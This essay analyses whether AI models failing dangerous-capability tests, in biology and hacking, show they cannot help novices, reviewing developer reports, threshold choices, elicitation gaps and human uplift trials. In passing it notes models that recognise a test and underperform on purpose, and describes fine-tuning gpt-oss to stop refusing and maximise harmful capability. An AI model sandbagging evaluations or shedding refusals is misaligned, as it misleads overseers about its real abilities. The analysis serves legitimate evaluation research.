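The re-run doesn't show that Meta was wrong about real attacks. Glazunov and Brand wrote that models still had to improve substantially before they could make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work, much of which is finding where to look in a large system. So the models were much better at the test than Meta had thought, but professionals still had little use for them. Neither team examined what the models could do for a beginner.

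Tests of other abilities have produced similar jumps. In a June 2025 critique of developers' reports, Stein-Perlman pointed out that Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. On another set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had already got 0.51 from the previous model. Anthropic said that its scores and METR's weren't directly comparable. Stein-Perlman chose these cases because they looked bad, so they show that large errors happen but not how often.

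Prompts tuned for one model can also lower a later model's score. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reports that the model scored 0.355 on a set of AI research tasks, while the older Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440. Anthropic was still looking into the reasons, but noted that it had tuned the prompts and settings mainly for Sonnet 3.7. If Opus 4 was at least as good as Sonnet 3.7 at these tasks, its measured score was at least 0.085 too low.

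That error would not have changed the result, because Anthropic had decided in advance that a score below 0.6 would rule out the ability in question. Let S be the measured score, g the most that better prompts, tools or training could add to it, and L the line for failure. The failure is secure only if

S + g < L

For Opus 4, this holds if g is below 0.245. For GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer overflow tests, g was 0.95. Nobody can know g for certain, which is why Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests cannot establish an upper limit on a model's ability. But evaluators can learn something about g by trying hard to raise the model's score.

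They also have to allow for improvements after release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites Davidson and colleagues (2023), who found that better prompting, supporting software or training to use tools could each raise a model's benchmark scores to roughly the level of a significantly larger model's. The standard therefore asks developers to predict how much their model's performance will improve over the next three to six months, or over 12 to 24 months if they release it openly.

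A model that recognises a test may also do worse on purpose, and better tools won't necessarily correct for that.

### Training a model towards its worst case

Wallace and colleagues looked for g by doing what they feared an attacker might do. They assumed the attacker had machine-learning expertise, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but lacked the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's training methods to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. OpenAI did not release the resulting models.

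For biology, Wallace and colleagues rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions to practise on. Its scores rose substantially on many tests. They attribute most of the gain to the browser and the end of refusals, which means someone with far less money could get much of the same improvement. The model did very well on written questions about biology, but it still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though they had built a set of training examples to improve that skill. Taking the most common answer from many copies of the model didn't help either.

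The extra training improved hacking even less. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Web browsing helped the trained model make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures had general causes, such as misusing tools, running out of time or giving up too soon. Other ways of improving its performance added at most four percentage points. On simulated computer networks, every model the team tested scored zero unless it received hints.

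The team also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking exercise to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

These hacking gains are tiny compared with those Glazunov and Brand found, probably because gpt-oss had already learned to reason and use tools during its original training. GPT-4 Turbo had neither advantage when it took Meta's test. A developer who has already tested a model thoroughly has less reason to fear that someone else will get a far higher score from it.

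The study is fairly strong evidence about novices, because few of them could do what Wallace and colleagues did. The team noted that even assembling some of the training data probably takes more expertise than a novice has. But a novice could download a version that someone else had trained, and people have already published modified versions of many open models that no longer refuse requests. The study doesn't set a firm upper limit on how capable such versions could be, because Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training datasets and simple supporting software, and didn't try to restore the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data.

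OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and decided that even the specially trained versions did not reach the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. In biology, the High threshold concerns help given to novices with a basic relevant background.

OpenAI supported that conclusion partly by comparing the model with o3. The biology version of gpt-oss did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, and about as well on four tests from SecureBio. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High but, as Stein-Perlman complained, had not explained why. If OpenAI was wrong about o3, the comparison is no reason to think that gpt-oss was safe.

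*STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that comparing each model with others can have a "ratcheting" effect, in which the comparison models keep improving and hide how capable all the models have become. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this danger for open models. Their other evidence is that the model fell short of experts at correcting protocols. That finding doesn't rely on o3, though it does depend on which experts they chose for the comparison.

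### Where to draw the line

OpenAI used several kinds of expert score in the gpt-oss study.

| Test | Line | How OpenAI set it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in protocols (open-ended ProtocolQA) | 54% | Score of an expert at the 80th percentile |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | Score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question |
| Long written questions about biological threats | About 20% | Approximate expert score |

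The choice of threshold can decide whether a model fails. OpenAI's reports on o1 put the median expert at 42% on open-ended ProtocolQA and 57% on tacit knowledge. A model that scored 50% on the first and 75% on the second would beat the median expert on both tests but fall below both thresholds in the table.

Four out of five experts score below a threshold set at the 80th percentile, and many of them could presumably help a novice. A threshold based on the experts' most common answers is in one sense even higher, because it reflects what a group can do by pooling its knowledge. A novice could be much better off with just one competent adviser than with none.

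High pass marks also tend to be imprecise. For the gpt-oss study, OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench, a test based on protocols that experts had used themselves and that nobody could find online. Twelve other experts with PhDs each answered 52 questions, one per protocol, and OpenAI again set the pass mark at the 80th percentile. With 12 people, that is close to the third-best score, so one unusually good or bad participant could move it noticeably. A model's score would also be imprecise, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way if it scored 50% on the 52 questions.

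A developer can still reply that a model may have to outscore experts on a written test before it can coach a novice as well as they do. This suggests that a model above the expert threshold might be safe, but it doesn't justify confidence that a model just below the threshold is safe.

A fixed score, like Anthropic's 0.6 for AI research tasks, avoids the problem of choosing experts, but the developer then has to justify the number. Anthropic said it had chosen a conservative figure. It was confident that a model scoring below 0.6 couldn't do the work of an entry-level researcher, while a model that scored higher would need closer study but wouldn't necessarily be dangerous. That seems to me the right way to use a rule-out line, though the choice of 0.6 still rests on Anthropic's judgement.

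The developer must also decide whether to count a model's average result or its best. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4 had to speed up a program that trains a small language model, and passing required a fourfold speed-up. The model failed because it averaged just under threefold, though its best result was better than fourfold. Which result better measures the help a novice would get depends on whether the novice could recognise the best one. A novice who can run and time a program could pick the fastest version, but one given ten laboratory plans may not know which would work.

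Even a test's answer format can hide an improvement between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares two ways of scoring the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI used an easier version, in which the model chose one correct answer, and both o1 and o3 scored 59%. When SecureBio required the models to select every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments.

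Mistakes in the answer key can also cause a capable model to fail. If the key is wrong on 10% of the questions, a model that knows every answer will score about 90% and fail if the developer has set a fixed pass mark of 95%. The mistakes matter less when the pass mark is the experts' score on the same questions, because they lower that score too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that overly strict grading, such as rejecting a correct answer in different units, can make a capable model look weak too. It asks developers to explain who wrote the key, whether other experts checked it and what happened to ambiguous questions.

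### Lines that nobody states

A reader can't judge any of these choices if the developer doesn't reveal them. Stein-Perlman's complaint about unexplained results applied to hacking as well as biology. OpenAI said its models didn't have dangerous hacking abilities because they couldn't do well enough on professional-level exercises. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of those exercises, and OpenAI didn't say how many a model would have to solve to count as dangerous.

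Anthropic published more of its thresholds, but Stein-Perlman found that it mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests its conclusions depended on. Anthropic also changed how it used its version of LAB-Bench. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said that models now scored too high on this test for the results to rule out danger. For Claude 4, it reported that the models were below the test's threshold and didn't mention its earlier view.

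*STREAM (ChemBio)* is meant to fix this. It lists 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, developed in consultation with 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. One criterion is that the developer should state which scores would be strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. Another is that the developer should state what results would have changed its overall conclusion.

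In the standard's invented example of a good answer, a developer tells British and American government institutes in advance that it will raise a model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions are met. One condition is that the model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that it raises novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. Failing one test would therefore not rule out a higher rating. Outsiders could also check whether the developer kept to its plan.

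Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025 against the standard, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the best-documented test in each report, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. None of the companies met the criteria for giving a sample question, fully describing how it had brought out the model's ability, or stating what would have changed its conclusion. Readers would need the last two details to judge whether a model had really failed.

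The audit also shows how much it can matter when a developer leaves out expert scores. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini, because the experts had taken the harder version of that test. Even so, it would be hard to argue from these results that Gemini knew less than a specialist.

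Reed and colleagues chose the three reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the audit may overstate the quality of the industry's reporting as a whole. The three reports also predate the standard, so the audit may understate the quality of more recent ones. Righetti worked on both the standard and the audit, though the team sent its assessments to the companies and considered their objections. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer can satisfy every criterion and still use a poor test.

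Developers may have good reasons to keep some details private. Describing how evaluators got a model to perform at its best could help attackers do the same, and a developer weighing many kinds of evidence may not be able to reduce its decision to a formula. Reed and colleagues accept both points, but suggest that a developer share sensitive details with an independent reviewer and publish a provisional set of warning signs, which the developer could later revise.

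### What developers concluded from 2025 on

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could have cited the model's failures on some tests as evidence of safety. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the company reported that the model couldn't consistently carry out short computational biology tasks or a set of creative biology tasks, even with specialised tools. On both, it performed about as well as Sonnet 3.7. Experts who probed the new models for dangerous abilities found critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

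The same experts, however, had found substantially greater risk from Opus 4 at some stages of acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help novices with basic science or engineering backgrounds, so it added its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

This was a sensible way to treat the failures, since a beginner copying a known method has little need for computational biology or inventive research. The errors the experts found are more relevant, but Anthropic said only that those errors would have stopped "many actors".

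The company also had evidence from a trial, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Each group had eight to ten people, who had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

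Such small groups can't measure uplift precisely. If individual scores typically varied by about 20 percentage points, the difference between two groups of nine would have a margin of error of about 20 points. The trial could then detect an improvement over the control group's 25% if the other group scored 50%, but might easily miss one if it scored 40%.

Anthropic made this worse by setting the line at five times the control group's score, so any error in that score also moved the line. The line would have been 100% if the control group had averaged 20%, and 150% if it had averaged 30%.

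The trial also tested only written plans. As Ho and Berg note, Anthropic said it wasn't sure how uplift in its evaluations translated into real-world uplift, and that it had funded longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill. A result below the line would have been weak evidence that Opus 4 couldn't help a novice. Even with a result above it, the trial wouldn't have shown whether the novice could carry out the plan.

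Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time as Opus 4, but deployed it under the less demanding ASL-2 standard because it judged that the model remained below the thresholds of concern. Stein-Perlman objected that being less capable than Opus 4 didn't show that Sonnet 4 lacked dangerous abilities, and that Anthropic hadn't said which results it had based its judgment on.

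In July 2025, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, by treating it as High in biology. OpenAI had found earlier that web browsing substantially raised models' scores on biology tests. In August, it cleared the specially trained gpt-oss partly because that model was no better than o3. OpenAI's threshold for helping novices therefore lay somewhere between o3 and ChatGPT agent, which were released only three months apart.

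*Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a policy that the company adopted in February 2026. Anthropic now puts less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, which it updates in regular reports. This makes the company less likely to clear a dangerous model because of one badly chosen test. But it could also make it harder for outsiders to tell what evidence would have changed a decision. The 2025 reports were already weakest on this point.

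In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, so it no longer claimed that the model couldn't help people with basic technical training. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, the threshold that concerns novel weapons.

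## Whether a model's own score predicts what a novice achieves with it

An expert-level test gives only a model-alone score, however carefully evaluators run it and set its pass mark. To conclude that a model can't help novices, a developer also needs to know how that score relates to the assisted score, the score a novice gets on the same questions while using the model. Few studies report both scores. The most detailed in biology is a trial by Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities. It compared models, specialists, novices with AI and novices with only the internet.

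### How the trial worked

All 57 participants (ten who answered written questions and 47 who did longer tasks) counted as biology novices based on their self-reported backgrounds. Not all were typical beginners, since some had experience testing language models and one person working without AI mentioned past laboratory work in their notes.

Participants with AI could use several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and could compare the answers. About once an hour, they could also ask Gemini Deep Research, which searches the internet and writes a report. Every half hour, participants entered their best answer so far and how confident they were in it.

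There were eight sets of tasks, and none involved a laboratory. Three used all-or-nothing marking: the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT); the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, on practical work with disease-causing organisms; and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, on basic laboratory techniques. The other five were LAB-Bench, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of short-answer research questions, a set of three coding tasks, and a long virology problem for which participants had up to 13 hours.

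Across the whole study, access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% after statistical adjustment, making them about three and a half times as accurate. The paper's abstract describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. For a novice who starts at 5%, that ratio corresponds to about 18% accuracy with AI, and the interval to between 12% and 27%.

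### Four scores on the same questions

The table gives unadjusted scores on the individual tests, which are often higher than the overall estimates. A dash means the paper's text gives no figure.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
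| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

On VCT, novices with AI got more than five times as many questions right as novices without it, and they outscored the virologists. That doesn't make them better virologists, because they had three to six times as long per question and the virologists couldn't use AI. The novices with AI also scored well below the best model, o3, which had scored 43.8% on VCT by itself.

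The molecular biology test shows that novices can fail to use much of a model's ability. Models alone comfortably beat the experts, but novices using models did not. It is unclear from the paper whether 49.2% is the average or the best model's score. Either way, the models scored more than twice as high on this test as on Humanity's Last Exam, yet novices using them did slightly worse on this test than on that exam.

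One explanation is that novices trusted the models too little. Of those with AI, 83% tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure which model's answer to believe. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring makes sense when the models are far more accurate than the user, but it would serve a beginner poorly if the model were often wrong.

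Novices also had trouble judging their own answers. When they were completely confident, those with AI were right about 45% of the time, and those without it about 35%. A confident wrong answer that loses one mark in an exam might waste weeks of work in a long project, so gains in exam accuracy may overstate how much AI would help a novice with such a project.

The trial also offers some support for the tests that developers use. The researchers used a language model to classify participants' notes and found that AI raised the share of responses in which someone corrected a major error by about 37 percentage points, though this estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 6 to 67 points. If AI helps novices mainly by correcting their errors, a troubleshooting test measures something they need. However, participants most often rated explanations as the most useful kind of help,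 and only 12% chose finding errors.

### When the novice beats the model

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of extremely hard questions from many academic fields, comes closest to the case that matters for a rule-out, in which a model does badly by itself. On the 18 questions in the trial, the models averaged 10.7%, while novices using them scored 27.8%. This contradicts the natural assumption that novices do no better than the model they use (A ≤ M). A developer relying on that assumption would have predicted that novices would score at most about 11%, or 21% if it had used the best model's score.

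The evidence is thin, however. One person answered each question, so the novices' 27.8% means five right answers out of 18, and the best model's 21.1% is equivalent to about four. Novices with a 21.1% chance on each question would still get five or more right about a third of the time. The gap with the average model is harder to explain by luck, since novices with a 10.7% chance on each question would do that well only about 4% of the time. But the novices could choose between several models, so the average may not be the right comparison.

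Some participants also found questions from this exam posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. Anyone who found an answer there could have beaten the model without its help. The size of the uplift is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI did better than the control group on this exam but show the control group's score only on a chart.

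The comparison also favoured the novices, because each model answered from a single prompt, while a person could spend up to four hours on a question and use Deep Research. Giving the models more time and a search tool might have closed the gap.

A model can also score lower than its user because it refuses questions. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4, which participants could use from partway through the trial, and the later GPT-5.4 refuse between 35% and 90% of the questions in the human pathogen and molecular biology tests. Once SecureBio corrects for refusals, both do better than a newer pre-release model. If a model refuses a novice's question, the novice can rephrase it or try another model.

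It isn't clear how often participants had to do this. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, writes in its summary of the trial that nearly 90% of participants indicated "no meaningful barriers" from the models' safeguards. But that figure includes everyone whose notes didn't mention a difficulty with the safeguards, and some of them may have had one without writing it down.

### When AI added nothing

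Novices with AI outscored the control group on every set of tasks except the long virology problem. On that problem, the control group averaged 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 15 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

The researchers think AI made no difference because they had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject and up to two hours to study it. That removed much of the need to search for information. The models didn't receive the paper when they worked alone, but they consistently found relevant literature. A novice who started without the paper might therefore have gained a lot from AI.

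If that explanation is right, uplift depends heavily on what the control group already has. The same model could be very useful to someone who doesn't know where to begin and no use to someone who already has the right paper, but its score when tested alone would be the same in both cases.

The three coding tasks also gave mixed results. On one, novices with AI scored 77.8% and the control group scored 16.7%, the largest gap in the study. On another, both groups scored zero.

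### A model that scored about zero

In OpenAI's results, GPT-4o seems to have failed completely on its own and still helped novices a great deal. It scored about 0% by itself on long written biology questions. Novices scored 20% to 30% with only the internet and 50% to 70% with GPT-4o's help. Experts with only the internet scored 30% to 50%.

Righetti compiled these scores from separate OpenAI reports. The human scores come from the system card for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, and the model's own score comes from the card for o1-preview, published a month later. OpenAI did not say whether it changed the questions or the marking in between.

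The novices' gains are another reason not to take the zero literally, because a model that knew nothing about the questions could hardly have raised their scores so much. Either the two tests were different or the zero badly understated what GPT-4o knew. Possible causes of such an understatement include refusals, as with gpt-oss, and strict marking.

The GPT-4o figures suggest that a developer could have recorded a total failure for a model that more than doubled some novices' scores, though they don't show that a model lacking the relevant knowledge can teach.

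### Strong models and weak results

In other studies, models did very well alone, but people gained little from using them. In one, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025), researchers gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do, such as see a doctor or call an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three language models or, in the control group, any source they liked.

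On average, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right course of action 56.3% of the time when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models identified a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group on either measure.

In the conversations, people often left out details the model needed, and when a model did suggest a relevant condition, they didn't always include it in their final answer. A beginner with a failed laboratory experiment would face both problems and would probably find it even harder to know which details matter.

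The Oxford study's results may differ from the biology trial's partly because of how people put their questions. In the biology trial, by Zhang and colleagues, a specialist had already described each problem in the right terms, and about 80% of participants with AI asked a model directly for an answer, for example by pasting in the question. Participants in the Oxford study had to decide for themselves what to tell the model. Real novices would usually have to do the same, so the biology trial may overstate how much of a model's knowledge they could use.

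In *ChatBench* (2025), Chang, Anderson and Hofman took 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and had people answer them in conversation with one of two models. The dataset contains more than 7,000 conversations. Even on these exam questions, a model's accuracy alone did not predict the accuracy of people using it, and the mismatch varied between subjects such as mathematics, physics and moral reasoning.

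The stronger model's lead over the weaker one also shrank when people used them. This matters for developers who clear a model because it scores below one they already consider safe, or who treat a difference in test scores as a difference in danger. If the same happens in biology, a model that scores much lower than the leading ones might help novices almost as much. However, MMLU questions are very different from laboratory work, and many people can answer some of them without help.

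### Uplift that varied between fields

Knowledge tests leave out much of what goes into planning an attack, and the Amazon trial by Gupta and colleagues tested planning directly. Participants in each field received the same fictional attacker, target and budget, then wrote a plan covering every stage from getting materials to avoiding the authorities. Technical specialists judged the science, and specialists in terrorism or security judged whether the attacker could carry out the rest without being caught.

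The researchers divided participants into three groups. One wrote plans without the model and revised them with it on a second day, another only wrote plans without it, and the last had it from the start. This let the researchers measure separately how much the model helped people begin a plan and how much it helped them improve one. Nobody revised a plan without the model, however, so some of the measured improvement could have come from having a second day. The researchers required a gain on both measures, which reduces the risk that this would produce a false alarm.

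Radiology was the only field with material uplift, and people there who had the model from the start made clear technical gains. In chemistry, the model brought no technical gain but came close to the threshold for helping people revise the operational side of a plan. Biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. In at least one field, the model's effects on new plans and revised plans went in opposite directions.

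The radiological groups were the smallest, so small samples don't explain why only one field crossed the threshold. The model may not fully explain it either. Participants in the nuclear part needed no relevant training, while those in the other parts had taken at least one college course. The nuclear scenario also had ten times the budget and involved smuggling material instead of producing a weapon.

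Gupta and colleagues conclude that such differences between fields can't be predicted "from general benchmarks alone". Their trial covered one model and four fields, which isn't enough to establish that, but it is a good reason not to assume that a result in one field holds in another. A developer whose model fails a hard biology test, or provides no uplift in a biology trial, has learned little about whether it could help with a radiological plan.

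### How far one score limits the other

The ratio of the assisted score to the model-alone score is a rough way to compare the two, and it varies widely between tests. In the Oxford study, people identified relevant conditions at most 0.36 times as often as the models did alone. The ratio was about 0.5 on the molecular biology test, 1 on the human pathogen test, and 2.6 on Humanity's Last Exam (1.3 when compared with the best model). If a new model scored 20% on a test where experts average 22%, novices using it could score anywhere from 7% to 52%, depending on which of these ratios applied.

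The evidence is much better at the low end of that range. The Oxford study, which had over a thousand participants, shows that a model can score high without giving novices any uplift. But this mainly weakens the argument that a model is dangerous because it passed a test. The rule-out inference is weakened only if models that score poorly can still help novices a lot, and the evidence for that is 18 exam questions and a set of GPT-4o scores from different reports. In both cases, better testing might also have raised the model's score.

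The inference can fail even if novices score lower than the model, though, because they start so low. On VCT, novices with AI scored about 63% of what o3 scored alone. If that ratio held for a weaker model that scored 15%, well below the virologists' 22%, novices using it would score a little over 9%, nearly double the 5% they scored with only the internet. A written test can't show whether four more right answers in a hundred would be meaningful help.

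## Whether help counts when the hardest step stays hard

If one necessary step stays hard, a model could help a novice with the rest of the work on a biological weapon without making success much more likely. How much the help matters depends on how often novices already complete the steps the model can't help with.

### A five-step example

In this invented project, the model helps with the three easier steps but not with the two hardest.

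| Step | Success with only the internet | Success with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | 60% | 75% |
| 3 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 80% | 90% |
| All five | 3.9% | 5.8% |

The overall success rate is the product of the success rates of the five steps. Novices are about 1.5 times as likely to finish with the model, but that is only two more successes per hundred people. Perfect help with the three easier steps would raise the overall rate to just 9%. Raising the rate for a single hard step from 30% to 45% would raise the overall rate about as much as all the help shown in the table.

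In the extreme case of the argument from the hardest step, the success rate at one of the hard steps is zero, so help with the other steps makes no difference. But a failed test can show at most that the model doesn't raise the success rate at the step tested. It doesn't show how often novices succeed at that step without the model. In the example, novices pass each hard step 30% of the time on their own, so help with the other steps could still more than double their overall success rate.

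Multiplying the rates in the table assumes the steps are independent, meaning someone who passes step 3 is no more likely than anyone else to pass step 4. In practice, careful and able people tend to do well at both. If the same 30% of novices passed both hard steps, about 13% would finish without the model instead of 3.9%.

Repeated attempts also increase the number of successes the model adds. If novices can try each hard step three times, and each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, they pass each step about 66% of the time. About 19% then finish without the model and 28% with it. The ratio is still about 1.5, but the model now adds nine successes per hundred people instead of two. Time often limits how many attempts people get, so a model that speeds up the easy steps can improve their chances at the hard ones even if it gives no useful advice about them.

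### A trial in a working laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the best public evidence on how this works with real people. The research nonprofit Active Site ran it from June to August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. The 153 novices had eight weeks to work on five tasks, and half of them could use AI.

Three core tasks represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus. The other two tasks were a pipetting warm-up and measuring RNA. The researchers used a harmless virus and kept the tasks separate, so nobody used their assembled DNA to make the virus.

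Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

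The success rates below come from the paper and from the team's own summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, five without AI and four with it. The largest gain was in cell culture, where the result just missed significance (P = 0.059). The researchers tested only for a benefit from AI and didn't correct for testing several tasks, and both choices make a significant result easier to get. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was larger and significant, at 79.7% with AI against 62.5% without. That comparison is less reliable, because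 the people who kept attending may have differed between the two groups.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore modestly reduce novices' chance of success or more than double it.

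The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. That count is less conclusive than 22 independent comparisons would be, because anyone who reached a late step in a task had also passed the earlier ones, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead. An analysis that accounted for the order of the steps put the probability that AI helped people progress at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

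### Where AI helped and where it didn't

To decide how many people to recruit, the researchers estimated how much AI would help with each core task. They expected the largest gain in cloning and the smallest in cell culture, but found the reverse.

| Task | Assumed gain from AI | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 5 points | 14 points |
| Molecular cloning | 27 points | −3 points |
| Virus production | 21 points | 6 points |

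Cell culture is a standard example of work that needs tacit knowledge, which people usually learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the novices without AI succeeded at it, and they had no teacher. Hong and colleagues call this success rate much higher than anticipated, although they had assumed 53% when planning the trial. Novices with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

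This is evidence against treating hands-on skill as a barrier that models can't lower, which is how OpenAI treated it when it released o1-preview. It fits Ho and Berg's suspicion that sceptics overstate the importance of physical skill. But cell culture is only one technique, and more than four in five people in each group failed at virus production, which also takes practical skill.

Some of the novices' skill probably came from watching other people work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. A video can show how to hold a flask or what healthy cells look like, both of which are hard to describe in text.

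In cloning, people had to work out exactly which pieces of DNA and materials would produce a given design. Models often got both wrong. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

That supports the rule-out inference when developers apply it one step at a time. In December 2025, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute described the same weakness. Models could find the DNA sequences they needed in online databases but struggled to complete a whole design, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. A developer who had seen a model fail such a test could have correctly predicted that it would give novices little help with cloning. The result also counts in favour of cloning tests, which had seemed largely unrelated to coaching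 a beginner when o1-preview failed one.

The evidence from this task is weak, though. Only 12 people with AI and 14 without it completed the cloning, so the true effect of AI could be anything from cutting success by more than half to raising it by about 70%. The AI group was ahead at every earlier stage and fell behind only at the last.

Even if AI had not helped with cloning, it could still have had a large effect on the whole sequence. Without AI, 14 people completed the cloning but only five completed all three core tasks. If AI had given perfect help with the other two tasks, all 14 could have finished, nearly three times as many. A failed cloning test would have been good evidence about that step, but it would not have ruled out what many people would call meaningful help.

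The gains in other tasks didn't result in more people completing all the core tasks. Fourteen people with AI produced the virus, compared with nine without it. But only four of the fourteen had also completed the other core tasks, compared with five of the nine.

### How much the overall result can show

Active Site attributes the low completion rate to the chance of passing all three core tasks being the product of the chances of passing each one. If the tasks had been independent, about 1.2% of people without AI and 2.0% of those with it would have finished, or roughly one person in each group. Five people without AI and four with it actually finished.

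Part of the reason is that people could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. But even allowing for that, only about two people in each group would be expected to finish if success at cloning and success at virus production were independent, so the same people seem to have done well at both. Hong and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture, while earlier biology experience made no clear difference. A few able people can therefore decide the result, and Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants could also change it.

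The trial was designed to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%. Because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers expected, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. Even for an odds ratio of 3, the chance was only 73%.

So the trial can't show that AI gave no help, but it makes a very large effect unlikely. The 95% interval for the core sequence runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. This could somewhat reassure a developer who counts only a fivefold increase as meaningful, as Anthropic did in its trial of written plans, but not one who is worried about a doubling, which is within the interval.

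### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

| Group | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
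| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, mainly because they greatly overestimated what novices could do without AI. This fits research on how experts misjudge beginners. The error matters for safety cases because developers often rely on experts to say which steps would stop a novice. But with only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups are uncertain.

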